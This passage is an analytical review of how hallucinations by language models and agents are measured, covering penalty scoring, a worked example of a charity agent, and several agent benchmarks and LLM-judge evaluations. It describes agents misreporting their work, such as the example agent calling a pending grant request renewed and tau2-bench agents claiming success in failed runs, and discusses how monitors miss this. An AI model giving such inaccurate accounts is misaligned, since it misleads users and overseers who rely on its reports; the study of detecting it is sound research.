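Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. A test that states its penalties may therefore measure how well a model follows scoring rules rather than how it behaves in ordinary use. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) avoids this problem by testing products that answer from a collection of documents without disclosing the penalty to them. It deducts 4 points for each error, so answering is worthwhile only above 80% confidence. But a product can then lose points for using a different threshold that suits its users better.

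No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Expanding an acronym incorrectly does little harm, but giving the wrong weight limit for an elevator could kill someone. Publishing scores at several penalties would let readers choose the one closest to their situation. But leaderboards need one headline number, so whoever picks the penalty partly determines the ranking.

Scoring only three outcomes also leaves out answers that express partial confidence. "I would guess 1998, but check the annual report" is more useful than an unqualified "1998" or a refusal, and Kalai and colleagues agree that evaluations should eventually handle such answers.

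Penalties can also encourage too much caution. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested instructions that made models abstain when they lacked evidence. Two GPT-4o models had hallucination rates of 0% on its 50 main questions but declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The paper counts a hallucination only when a model answers a question it should have declined, so a wrong answer to an answerable question would not raise the rate. In a second test, the models should have declined all 100 questions, so a program that always replied "ABSTAIN" would have scored perfectly.

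A high penalty for wrong answers magnifies the effect of the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose a model answers every question correctly and the evaluator wrongly marks 2% of its answers as errors. With no penalty, the model's average score is 0.98. With a penalty of 9 points, each of those mistakes lowers the total by 10 points instead of 1, and the average falls to 0.80. A model that declined the questions the evaluator tends to misgrade would score higher, even though it knew the answers.

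It is still uncertain how much accuracy-only leaderboards contribute to hallucination. Kalai and colleagues show that these leaderboards reward guessing, and developers probably respond to that, since they use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model. But the SimpleQA experiment measured how a safeguard scores under different rules, not whether developers adopt safeguards when the rules change. A better test would be to train otherwise identical models, select some by accuracy and others by a score that penalizes errors, and compare how often they make things up for ordinary users.

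## What changes when the output is an agent's trajectory?

An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as search engines, web browsers and email. Its trajectory is the full record of its reasoning, its actions and what it observed. An evaluator can check the agent's final answer like any other text, but checking only the answer would miss a form the agent wrongly submitted or a fact it made up along the way.

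### One run, step by step

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides each step into three parts. The reasoning is the text the model writes before it acts, the action is usually a call to a tool, and the observation is what the tool returns.

Suppose a charity asks an agent to find out how the Marlow clinic's patient numbers changed in 2024. If they fell by more than 10%, the agent should add the clinic to a review list. Otherwise, it should renew the clinic's grant. Either way, it should then report back.

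| Step | Reasoning | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the clinic's annual report | Search the files | One match, the 2024 report |
| 2 | The report should have the figures | Open the report | "Patients: 4,773 in 2023; 4,200 in 2024 (−12%)" |
| 3 | Patient numbers rose by 12%, so I should renew the grant | Open the grants page | A renewal form |
| 4 | Numbers are up, so the clinic qualifies | Submit the form | "Request received. Awaiting approval." |
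| 5 | The grant is renewed, so I should record why | Save a note: "Grant renewed, patient numbers up 12%" | "Note saved" |
| 6 | The task is complete | Report: "Patient numbers rose by 12%, so I renewed the grant" | None |

In step 3, the agent reads a fall as a rise, which leads it to submit the wrong form. In step 5, it treats a request awaiting approval as a completed renewal. The final report repeats both errors without hedging.

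### Why single-answer evaluators struggle

An evaluator checks a summary against one fixed source text, but checks this run against the charity's instructions, the agent's earlier steps and five tool results, some of which may soon be out of date. If the evaluator opened the grants page a week later, the finance office might have approved the request, and the false statement in step 5 would look true. The evaluator therefore needs the tool results as they were when the agent acted.

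The most harmful step, submitting the form, is an action, which an evaluator cannot look up like a claim. It would have been right if patient numbers had risen. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a command to click the button "a339", which means nothing without the page and the steps that led there. An evaluator can use the agent's reasoning to link an action to a claim, such as "numbers are up" in step 4. If the log contained only actions, the evaluator could not tell whether the agent had misread the report, forgotten the 10% rule or opened the wrong form.

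Later steps can also be faithful to an earlier error. The final report agrees almost perfectly with the note from step 5. If an evaluator used the whole log as its source text and kept the best match for each sentence, as SummaC does, it would count the agent's own note as strong support for the false report. The evaluator should compare claims with tool results and leave out text the agent wrote. Even that can fail if the agent reopens the note, because the false claim then comes back as a tool result.

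When an agent repeats an error, the hallucination rate again depends on the denominator. In four of the six steps, the agent says or assumes that patient numbers rose, so 67% of steps contain a hallucination. It introduces new errors in only two steps, or 33%, and the rate per run is 100%.

In our example, the evidence is one step before the misreading. Real runs can be much longer. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, examined 20 runs by research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a report. Each run had about 155 actions and 286 claims, so the evidence for a sentence in the report could be a hundred actions earlier. The evidence could also be missing from the log. For example, the web interface of Grok, an agent they tested later, does not show the agent's planning.

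Finally, the result can be right even when a step is wrong. If the agent had misread −12% as −21%, it would still have added the clinic to the review list, as the charity wanted. Liu, Yang and colleagues count a trajectory as hallucinated only if its final answer is wrong, so they would not count this one as hallucinated.

### Finding the responsible step

When a run fails, developers want to know which step to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. The steps before it stay the same, while those after it can change. If several mistakes are decisive, the earliest is the responsible step:

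responsible step = min { t : the original run fails, but the run with step t corrected succeeds }

Liu, Yang and colleagues use the same definition for hallucinations, with a wrong final answer as the failure.

In the clinic run, correcting step 3 means replacing the misreading with "patient numbers fell by 12%". The agent would then add the clinic to the review list and, if it made no new mistakes, report this correctly. Correcting step 4 would also work, because the agent could reread the figures before submitting anything. Step 5 is too late if the charity can't withdraw the request. Although the harm occurred at step 4, steps 3 and 4 are both decisive, so step 3 is responsible because it came first.

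The definition is not entirely clear about what happens after the correction. In the original version, later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), the same agents continue from the corrected step and may make further mistakes. Suppose our agent had harmlessly searched the wrong folder in step 1 before finding the report. If we corrected that slip and every later step, the run would succeed and step 1 would be blamed for the failure. If we corrected only the slip, the agent might well misread the report again, in which case step 1 would not be decisive.

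Some failures have no single responsible step, because correcting any one step would not prevent them. Suppose additions to the review list also needed approval, and the agent would again report a pending request as complete. Correcting step 3 would lead to the right request but a false report, while correcting step 5 would leave the wrong request in place. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) therefore looks for a set of steps that together caused the failure. The LongRCA dataset, which *CoLFA* (2026) describes, instead labels the earliest error that contributed to the failure and was never corrected, which here would still be step 3.

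Other failures require two mistakes, so correcting either one prevents them. The earliest-step rule counts only the earlier one. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) divides the blame between the two steps using Shapley values, which average how much each step's mistake adds to the risk of failure with and without the other mistake.

In one of Shah's artificial tests, a run failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The published figures imply that each step went wrong in 30% of reruns. The failure rate is then 9% if both steps are rerun, 30% if one is rerun and the other's original mistake is kept, and 100% if both mistakes are kept. Keeping one step's mistake therefore adds 21 percentage points when the other step is rerun and 70 when it is not, for an average of 45.5. Shah's method estimated 44 and 45 points for the two steps, close to that exact value.

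Reruns also vary by chance. If our agent misreads the report in only 20% of attempts, a rerun from step 1 will usually succeed, even though step 1 contained no mistake. Shah reruns the agent many times from each step, without supplying a correct action, and selects the latest step from which rerunning still clearly changes the outcome. In the clinic run, that would be step 3 if the agent never recovers after writing that numbers rose, or step 4 if it sometimes notices the error at that point. Shah has so far validated this method only on artificial examples with known causes.

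Reruns also take a lot of compute, since ten from each action of a 155-action run would require 1,550 partial runs. Some can't be done safely because they would submit real forms or send real emails. Others start from different evidence than the original run did, because web pages change.

Annotators usually have to imagine what correcting a step would have done. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labeling 184 failures for Zhang, Yin and colleagues, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. *AgentHallu*'s annotators initially agreed on whether a trajectory contained a hallucination 98.9% of the time, but on the responsible step only 77.9% of the time. They had seen possible steps suggested by language models, which may have raised their agreement on the step. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which studies groups of cooperating agents, agreement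 between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step.

A label for the responsible step also doesn't show whether the other steps are correct. *ReCast* (2026) states explicitly that the steps its own labels leave unmarked may contain errors. An evaluator that correctly flagged step 5 of the clinic run would therefore get no credit for it. To test whether an evaluator finds every hallucination, researchers need a separate label for each step.

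### Different ways to classify agent hallucinations

Researchers classify agent hallucinations by where they occur or by what they contradict. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) groups them by the stage of the agent's work. The table compares this scheme with three others and shows how each would probably classify the misreading in step 3.

| Scheme | Basis | Types | The misreading in step 3 |
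|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Stage of the agent's work | Reasoning, execution, perception, memorization, communication | Perception |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues | Kind of task | Planning, retrieval, reasoning, human interaction, tool use | Retrieval or reasoning |
| Zhang, Sun and colleagues | What the action contradicts | Instructions, history, observations | Observations |
| Zhan and colleagues | Where research goes wrong | Grounding, noise-induced, intent, propagation | Grounding |

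Classifying hallucinations by stage or task helps a developer decide which part of an agent to repair. The scheme in *MIRAGE-Bench* is more useful to an evaluator because each type specifies which reference to check the agent's output against.

The schemes also differ in how broadly they define hallucination. Lin and colleagues include any "fictitious or erroneous operations" that result from overconfidence, including doing parts of a task in the wrong order. *AgentHallu* includes incorrect calculations and unnecessary tool calls. It counts any trajectory that ended in a plausible but wrong answer as hallucinated, whatever mistake caused it, and 443 of its 693 trajectories meet that definition.

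Like Liu, Gangal and colleagues in the example of the missing "Submit" button, Zhang, Sun and colleagues separate hallucinated actions from ordinary mistakes. But they also count repeating a completed step as a hallucination, which an agent could do through poor planning without getting any fact wrong. They describe hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions, but an agent that invents a department's name may happen to get it right, just as a summary can add Buckinghamshire without support and be correct.

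The definition used for single answers still works if we ask whether a step states or assumes something that the instructions, history and observations do not support. By this test, the misreading in step 3 is a hallucination, but opening the wrong form by accident would not be.

### MIRAGE-Bench: judging one frozen step

Agents may behave differently each time they run, so a hallucination in one run may not appear in the next. *MIRAGE-Bench* gets around this by saving the moment just before a likely hallucination and asking each model for the next step only. Zhang, Sun and colleagues built these tests as follows:

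1. They studied failures in existing agent benchmarks and identified six situations that often led to hallucinations.
2. They selected or edited tasks to create those situations, then ran agents on them in six test environments, including simulated offices, websites and software projects.
3. They removed failures with other causes and chose steps where the agent had enough information to act faithfully.
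4. They saved the instructions, history and current observation as a snapshot.
5. OpenAI's o4-mini produced further versions by changing a small part of the observation, such as a colleague's question.

In one of the original runs, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to ask a simulated executive, Sarah Johnson, to approve the removal of some code repositories. She asked how long they would be offline. The agent told her "1-2 weeks", although nothing in its instructions or history gave an answer.

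We could build a similar test by saving the clinic run after step 4. A faithful model would report that the grant request is awaiting approval, and a hallucinating one would call it renewed. But the saved run would also contain the misreading from step 3, so a new model would have to work from a mistake it did not make.

An LLM judge, also o4-mini, grades each response with a prompt written for that type of risk. For unanswerable questions like Johnson's, it first extracts the question from the page, then reads the agent's reasoning and action. An agent that recognizes it can't answer gets 2 points. One that looks for the answer elsewhere gets 1, because the snapshot ends before anyone can see whether the search leads to an honest reply. Inventing an answer or ignoring the question gets 0. The hallucination rate is the share of snapshots with a score of 0:

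| Situation | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question the agent can't answer | 32.3% | 37.1% | 40.7% |
| An action without the expected effect | 38.5% | 20.5% | 46.2% |
| An impossible goal | 59.3% | 45.7% | 41.4% |
| Unclear or misleading instructions | 34.8% | 20.3% | 33.3% |
| Repeated actions in the history | 34.5% | 32.5% | 33.0% |
| Errors in the history | 31.1% | 18.5% | 23.8% |
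| A distracting pop-up | 0.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Overall | 33.9% | 29.0% | 32.4% |

The models' overall rates are within five points of each other, but their weaknesses differ. The rates do not show how often agents hallucinate in ordinary work, because the models are older and the snapshots come from moments chosen because hallucination was likely.

GPT-4o's hallucination rate was 33.9%, but the other 66% of its responses can include incomplete ones as well as faithful ones. If an incomplete response counts as half, GPT-4o's average score implies that about 48% of its responses were faithful and 18% were incomplete.

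To validate the judge, Zhang, Sun and colleagues collected human scores for 160 responses, divided about evenly among the three grades. The judge agreed with 75.6% of the human scores. Agreement expected by chance is about 33%, so kappa is roughly 0.63. The judge scored 78.9% of the hallucinated responses as 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as an alternative judge, scored 89.5% of them as 0, with almost the same overall agreement of 76.9%.

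The published figures don't include the rate at which the judge wrongly gave a 0 to other responses. If a third of the sample was hallucinated, the overall agreement is consistent with any rate from 0% to about 26%. A true hallucination rate of 30% could therefore be measured as anything from 24% to 42%.

Reordering the parts of the judge's prompt also changed some verdicts. Agreement with the original verdicts was 87.5% for one new layout and 77.5% for another.

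The paper offers repeated runs of three models as evidence that its rankings are stable, but the results are confusing. GPT-4o's overall rate (41.5%) is worse than that of the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B (37.7%), which reverses their order in the main results. But GPT-4o did about as well as Qwen or better in every situation, so the overall figures may contain an error.

### DeepHalluBench: checking a whole research run

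Zhan and colleagues built DeepHalluBench to examine complete runs by research agents. These agents repeatedly plan a search, run it and summarize what they find, then write a report. Most of the agents were commercial products without convenient logs, so the researchers reconstructed each run from what the web interface displayed. Language models then split the user's question into restrictions, the plans into actions, and the summaries and report into claims.

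The evaluator runs four checks:

1. **Claims.** It compares a claim in the report with the documents cited for it, and an earlier claim with everything the agent has retrieved. If the cited documents do not support a claim but another retrieved document does, the claim is misattributed. If no document supports it, it is normally fabricated. An earlier claim can still pass as a reasonable reflection on findings that the evaluator has already accepted.
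2. **Actions.** An LLM judge decides whether each action departs from the user's request or builds on a hallucinated claim.
3. **Restrictions.** The evaluator looks for restrictions that no action addressed, such as "full-time" in a job search.
4. **Use of evidence.** It groups similar passages, ranks the groups by relevance and penalizes the agent for ignoring good ones.

To check a claim, the evaluator retrieves up to five passages of 15 sentences. It accepts the claim if an entailment checker is more than 99% confident that it is supported, and otherwise sends it to an LLM judge. In one test, running the entailment checker first avoided about 40% of the calls to the judge without lowering accuracy.

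The penalty for an ignored group of passages is:

penalty = size of the group × number of lower-ranked groups used / rank of the group

If an agent ignores the second-ranked group, which contains three passages, but uses four less relevant groups, the penalty is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. The evaluator adds up the penalties and divides the sum by an estimate of the worst possible total. The score measures omissions, which are not hallucinations in the sense used for single answers.

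The claim check reached 95.2% accuracy on FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia, and 87.3% on SciFact-Open, a set of scientific claims. The lower figure is probably a better estimate of accuracy on new material because, judging by its name, the entailment checker was trained partly on FEVER, and Zhan and colleagues also used FEVER to choose settings. Neither dataset contains claims written by research agents.

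For the other checks, two annotators independently labeled the 20 runs mentioned earlier, which contain about 8,800 actions and claims. Their kappa of 0.83 measures their agreement with each other, not with the evaluator. The researchers used the agreed labels to improve the evaluator's prompts over three rounds. The share of items with discrepancies fell from 71% to 46%, then to 4%.

The final discrepancy rate of 4% may be too low, because the annotators appear to have used the same 20 runs throughout. It also conflicts with the paper's conclusion that the evaluator reached the "clean" level, which allows at most five minor discrepancies per run. If the 4% applies to all items, there are about 18 discrepancies per run. A test on new runs would better measure the evaluator's accuracy.

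To choose difficult questions, Zhan and colleagues ran two open-source agents on 322 candidates from three benchmarks and kept the 25 from each benchmark with the highest average hallucination scores. They added 25 questions that have no answer, for a total of 100. Because the evaluator's scores determined the selection, questions on which it wrongly flagged hallucinations were more likely to be chosen.

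These are the results for six research agents. The first two columns are shares of claims, the next two are shares of actions, and neglected restrictions are a share of all restrictions. The last column is the score for ignored evidence, where 0 is best.

| Agent | Fabricated | Misattributed | Off-task actions | Actions built on errors | Neglected restrictions | Ignored evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
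| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 18.8% | 0.28 |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 4.2% | 0.31 |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 18.4% | 0.39 |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 10.5% | 0.24 |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible | 0.48 |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 28.5% | 0.10 |

Fabricated and misattributed claims total 22% to 23% for Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity and Qwen. An evaluator that checked only whether the cited source supports each claim might have found almost no difference between them. The separate rates show that OpenAI's agent fabricated more claims than the other three but cited the wrong source less often. These rates may all be too low, because the judge's instructions tell it to accept a claim when the evidence is ambiguous.

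Few actions built on earlier errors, yet Zhan and colleagues name the spread of errors as a main cause of failure. They base this partly on a wider analysis that also links claims to earlier claims. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. Some of this early clustering is expected, because more steps follow an early error and can repeat it.

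Half of the benchmark consists of 25 questions with a short answer and 25 with no answer. The researchers ran every question twice and accepted the better result. Salesforce's agent had the highest overall accuracy, 40%, because it correctly rejected 80% of the unanswerable questions, but it got none of the answerable ones right. OpenAI's agent got 28% of each kind right. A program that always replied "no answer" would have scored 50%, higher than every agent tested.

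## How well do evaluators perform on agents, and what improves them?

Researchers have begun to test evaluators on whole agent runs as well as single answers. Liu, Yang and colleagues tested 13 LLM judges on the 693 runs in AgentHallu. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the HaluCheck benchmark to test 14 judges on both text and agent runs. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) compared a judge and several trained classifiers with human labels on Trajel, a set of 225 runs from simulated industrial maintenance.

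The simplest task is to decide whether a run contains a hallucination at all. These are the best results for LLM judges, with the Trajel figure calculated from the published counts:

| Benchmark | Judge | Judge released | Judge sees the correct answer | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHallu | GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | 73.2% |
| HaluCheck, English runs | GPT-5.4 | First half of 2026 | No | 72.4% |
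| HaluCheck, Chinese runs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | First half of 2026 | No | 64.6% |
| Trajel | Not named | Not stated | Yes | 70.7% |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. A judge that correctly classified 70% of hallucinated runs and 70% of clean ones would report a hallucination rate of 34% for an agent whose true rate was 10%.

### Telling hallucinated runs from clean ones

AgentHallu's runs average 7.6 steps and come from seven agent frameworks, mostly running on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The tasks include trivia, graduate-level science, competition math and sequences of tool calls. Each judge read the question and the full run, then decided whether the final answer was hallucinated. The human annotators had the correct answer and worked solutions from two language models, but the judges had neither. On a hard math problem, a judge had to solve the problem or spot the mistake, so the benchmark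 tests knowledge and reasoning as well as the ability to follow an agent's steps.

GPT-5 had the highest macro F1, 70.2, compared with 48.5 for random guessing. The eight open models averaged 45.8. Based on the published accuracy and recall, GPT-5 flagged about 64% of the hallucinated runs and 18% of the clean ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an F1 of 64.6, flagged 81% of the hallucinated runs and 52% of the clean ones. If 20% of an agent's runs were hallucinated, the measured hallucination rate would be about 27% with GPT-5 as the judge and 58% with Gemini.

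Evaluators would probably score higher on ordinary runs. Liu, Yang and colleagues removed every run on which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B fully agreed, then included the same four models among the 13 they tested. Selecting items by disagreement lowers the judges' scores, as it did on FaithBench. But GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were not used for selection, and their F1 scores were still only 64 to 65. Either the remaining runs are hard for most models, or these three make many of the same mistakes as the four used for selection.

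HaluCheck uses planted errors because natural ones are unpredictable and expensive to label. For text, language models altered names, numbers and other details in Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions. For agents, they changed one turn of an existing run so that the agent invented a premise, misused a tool or misread a result, then rewrote the later turns to fit. Three models had to approve each altered run. When people inspected 100 examples from each set, they accepted about 92% of the planted errors in the English agent runs and 84% in the Chinese ones, so some of the labels are wrong.

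Judges could answer "hallucinated", "not hallucinated" or "uncertain", and Qiu and colleagues gave half credit for "uncertain":

accuracy = (correct verdicts + 0.5 × uncertain verdicts) / all items

An uncertain verdict earns half a point, so a judge that marked every item as uncertain would score 50%. On English text, GPT-5-mini marked about 56% of the items as uncertain and scored 65.3%, while GPT-5.4 marked about 16% as uncertain and scored 71.3%. But GPT-5-mini's definite verdicts were right about 84% of the time, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.4. The ranking therefore depends on how much credit an uncertain verdict gets, which could be more than half a point if a person reviews every uncertain case. On agent runs, the judges almost never marked items as uncertain, so their scores there are close to ordinary accuracy.

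The best judge on text, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 85% in English and 84% in Chinese. The best scores on agent runs were 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese. Qiu and colleagues conclude that agent hallucinations are harder to detect, but in English at least eight of the 14 models scored higher on agent runs than on text. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored 63.5% on text and 70.6% on agent runs.

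On the text test, the judge gets no source and has to know the facts. On the agent test, it gets the user's request, the tool definitions and the tool results, so it can look for contradictions among them. Broad knowledge is therefore a large advantage only on the text test. The gap between the best scores on the two tests reflects both the difference between text and agents and the difference between factuality and faithfulness.

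The Chinese agent results are strange because 13 of the 14 judges scored between 45% and 55%, close to what guessing would achieve on a set where half the runs contained hallucinations. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored exactly 50% and never answered "uncertain", which is the result it would get by flagging every run. Its score for locating errors is also consistent with flagging every run. Averaged across models, the judges caught about 80% of the planted errors. If that average covers both languages, their average accuracy of 59% means they also flagged about 60% of the clean runs.

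Judges may be poor at reading these runs, or the "clean" runs may contain natural mistakes. Qiu and colleagues took the clean runs from existing collections of agent runs, and a judge that found a real error in one would be marked wrong. Their human check suggests bad labels are rare, but the reviewers were only confirming known labels. Language may not be the cause, because the Chinese and English runs come from different collections.

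Planted errors are useful for testing judges only if the judges that find them also find natural ones. Qiu and colleagues checked this by running all 14 judges on outside sets of natural hallucinations. For text, the judges' accuracy on planted errors correlated with their accuracy on natural errors at 0.95 in English and 0.87 in Chinese. For agents, where the natural errors came from AgentHallu, the correlation was 0.17 and not statistically significant.

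The paper still describes the agent results as strongly correlated, because other measures had higher correlations. Recall had a correlation of 0.87, but a judge that flags almost everything has high recall on any dataset, so this may only show that some judges flag more than others. Most of the judges also had similar accuracy on the English agent runs, which makes a correlation hard to detect. For now, HaluCheck's agent scores are weak evidence of how well a judge would find natural errors.

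The errors in Trajel occurred naturally in agent runs. In one run, a user asks whether the water flow in a chiller showed any anomalies in a certain week. The agent finds the right data and runs an anomaly detector, which returns nothing, but the agent reports that it detected anomalies. Human reviewers labeled 153 of 224 runs like this one (68%) as hallucinated.

The LLM judge flagged 141 of those 153 runs, but also 36 of the 71 clean ones. Its F1 was 0.855, not far above the 0.812 that flagging every run would give. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the human reviewers was 0.456. Badave and colleagues call this inter-judge agreement, although it doesn't compare two judges or two people.

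Even that figure may be too high. The paper describes the human review as blind, but according to its appendix, each reviewer's file contained the judge's verdict, with instructions to ignore it at first. The judge also did much worse on some types of error. It missed 17 of the 21 logical errors, where a conclusion does not follow from its premises, and 14 of the 17 references to events that never happened earlier in the run.

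### Finding the responsible step

To repair an agent, a developer needs to know where the error began. On AgentHallu, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at this when it read the whole run at once, naming the responsible step in 41.1% of the hallucinated runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. On HaluCheck, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.2% in English, but most of this gap is not due to newer models.

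The two benchmarks use different denominators to score how well a judge locates errors. AgentHallu divides by all hallucinated runs, so a hallucinated run that the judge misses counts as a failure to locate the error. HaluCheck divides only by the hallucinated runs that the judge flagged.

GPT-5-mini scored 35.0% on AgentHallu and 70.2% on HaluCheck's English runs. It flagged about 61% of AgentHallu's hallucinated runs, and counting only those runs, as HaluCheck does, would raise its AgentHallu score to about 58%. This difference in scoring accounts for almost two-thirds of the gap. Differences in the runs could explain the rest, because HaluCheck plants one error in a known place, while a natural run can contain several mistakes. Even AgentHallu's annotators did not always agree at first on which mistake was responsible.

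By the same calculation, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each found the right step in about 51% of the hallucinated AgentHallu runs they flagged. Gemini's published score is higher (41.1% compared with 32.7%) because it flagged more runs.

HaluCheck's denominator can also inflate the score of a judge that misses errors. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored highest at locating errors in the Chinese runs (68.1%), but its accuracy at telling hallucinated runs from clean ones was 46.1%, below chance. Anyone publishing a score for locating errors should also publish how many hallucinated runs the judge flagged.

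Judges often trace an error to the step that states it instead of the step that introduced it. In one AgentHallu run, an agent guessed in its first plan that Elsevier published a certain paper, and the guess shaped its searches. Qwen3-32B traced the error to step 4, where the agent gave Elsevier as its answer. In another run, a user wrongly told the agent that a bird in a video was a king penguin. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the final answer in step 10 as the source of the error, while the annotators chose step 8, where the agent accepted the user's claim. The equivalent mistake in the clinic run would be to trace the error to the final report instead of the misreading in step 3.

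Liu, Yang and colleagues also asked the judges to explain each error. GPT-5 graded these explanations from 1 to 5 by comparing them with annotators' explanations. On a sample of 100, its grades had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human grades, compared with 0.44 for ROUGE-L and 0.32 for BERTScore. The best judge's explanations averaged only 2.4. Some averages fall below 1, the lowest grade, so runs in which a judge missed the hallucination apparently counted as zero. This score, too, depends on both detecting a hallucination and understanding it.

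### Why tool errors looked so hard

The five commercial models located an average of 11.6% of AgentHallu's tool-use errors, compared with 54.9% of its reasoning errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on tool-use errors, at 19.4%. The paper's introduction gives 11.6% as Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, but its results list 14.6%.

Part of the problem is that the benchmark counts missing and unnecessary tool calls as hallucinations. In one run, an agent operating a car made an unnecessary call to release the brake pedal, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that the run contained no hallucination. Gemini had been asked whether the agent's final answer contradicted real-world facts or the correct answer to the question. An unnecessary call does not clearly do either, so Gemini may have followed its instructions and still been marked wrong.

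HaluCheck defines tool errors more narrowly, as invented tools and wrong or misplaced inputs, and gives judges the tool definitions. Its judges located about 51% of these errors, almost the same as for misread results and more than for planning errors (46%). These averages seem to count missed runs as failures, as AgentHallu does. The contrast suggests that tool errors are not always the hardest to locate. A judge needs to know which tools exist and whether an unnecessary call counts as an error.

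### Trained classifiers and the clarity signal

Badave and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on Trajel. One judges single steps, one checks whether each step is entailed by the earlier ones, and one judges the whole run. The entailment classifier had the best AUROC, 0.689, and the others reached 0.613 and 0.599. Training and testing used only 225 runs, so these results are weak evidence of what a well-trained classifier could do. The classifiers' precision was between 47% and 55%. Flagging runs at random would give 68% if the test items had the same proportion of hallucinations as the full dataset.

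A single yes-or-no signal did much better. When a run's reasoning was marked "clear and justified", it was hallucinated 9.1% of the time, and when it was not, 94.3% of the time. The AUROC was 0.908, and the published figures fit these counts:

| | Hallucinated | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Marked clear and justified | 5 | 50 |
| Not marked clear and justified | 149 | 9 |

Badave and colleagues conclude that lightweight monitors could use such signals to stop an agent before it does harm. But the clarity signal comes from an LLM judge that grades the run only after it has ended. In *AssetOpsBench* (2025), the benchmark that supplied the tasks and the software, the judge's prompt includes the agent's final response and the expected answer, neither of which exists while an agent is working on a new task.

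*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) lists clarity and hallucination among six scores for the same run, so the two may come from closely related judgments. *AssetOpsBench* compared its judge with four experts on 40 tasks, but only on task completion, data retrieval and verification of results, not on clarity.

The human hallucination labels also follow task success closely. Of the runs marked as completing the task, 2.3% were labelled as containing hallucinations, compared with 90.0% of the others. In this dataset, almost any reliable grade of success would therefore predict hallucination well, so the difference between 0.908 and 0.689 shows the value of knowing the answer more than the value of monitoring clarity. A fair test would have a judge assess clarity partway through each run, without the expected answer, and then compare its verdicts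 with what the agent did next.

### False reports of success

An agent's final message may claim work the agent never completed, as when the clinic agent said it had renewed the grant. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied such messages in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The benchmark checks whether the final state of its environment, such as the records in a database, matches the required one. The runs came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

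The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of these (36%) they claimed success in their final message. The share was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. By subject, it was 48% in retail tasks, 45% in airline tasks and 3% in telecom tasks. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks can check the state of the system, which may discourage false claims, but other differences between the tasks could also explain the gap.

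Advani tested five LLM judges on a mixture of these false successes and real ones, with several prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best AUROC, 0.640, when the agent's final message was removed, and scored 0.576 when given the complete run. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did worse. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier.

Confident wording seemed to raise the judges' ratings. When Advani compared false successes with runs whose final message admitted failure, the judges rated the false successes as more complete, although both groups had failed. The AUROC ranged from 0.18 to 0.30, whereas it should be about 0.5 for a judge unaffected by wording, because neither group deserves a higher rating.

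A simple classifier based on the frequency of words and word pairs reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks, but it depended heavily on vocabulary. When Advani trained classifiers on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or vice versa, the best AUROC was about 0.69. With 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new subject, it rose to between 0.79 and 0.83.

Advani also reports that reviewing the 10% of runs with the highest scores catches 72% of false successes with the classifier but only 13% with the best judge. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could find at most 22% of the false successes in its set by flagging 10% of the runs. The AUROC comparison does not have this problem, and it still favors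 the classifier.

A second experiment used only failed runs from AppWorld, a personal-assistant benchmark. The task was to separate agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure, and the judges' best AUROC was 0.54. Because every run had failed, even a perfect judge of completion would score about 0.5, so this result is not evidence that judges miss false successes.

The labels cover more than hallucination. A tau2-bench run counts as a false success if its final state is wrong and its last message sounds like a claim of success. If an agent refunds the wrong order and accurately says which order it refunded, it has failed the task, but its report is faithful to what it did. Some of the judges' apparent misses could be cases like this, which a hallucination evaluator should not flag.

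### What makes agent runs hard to judge?

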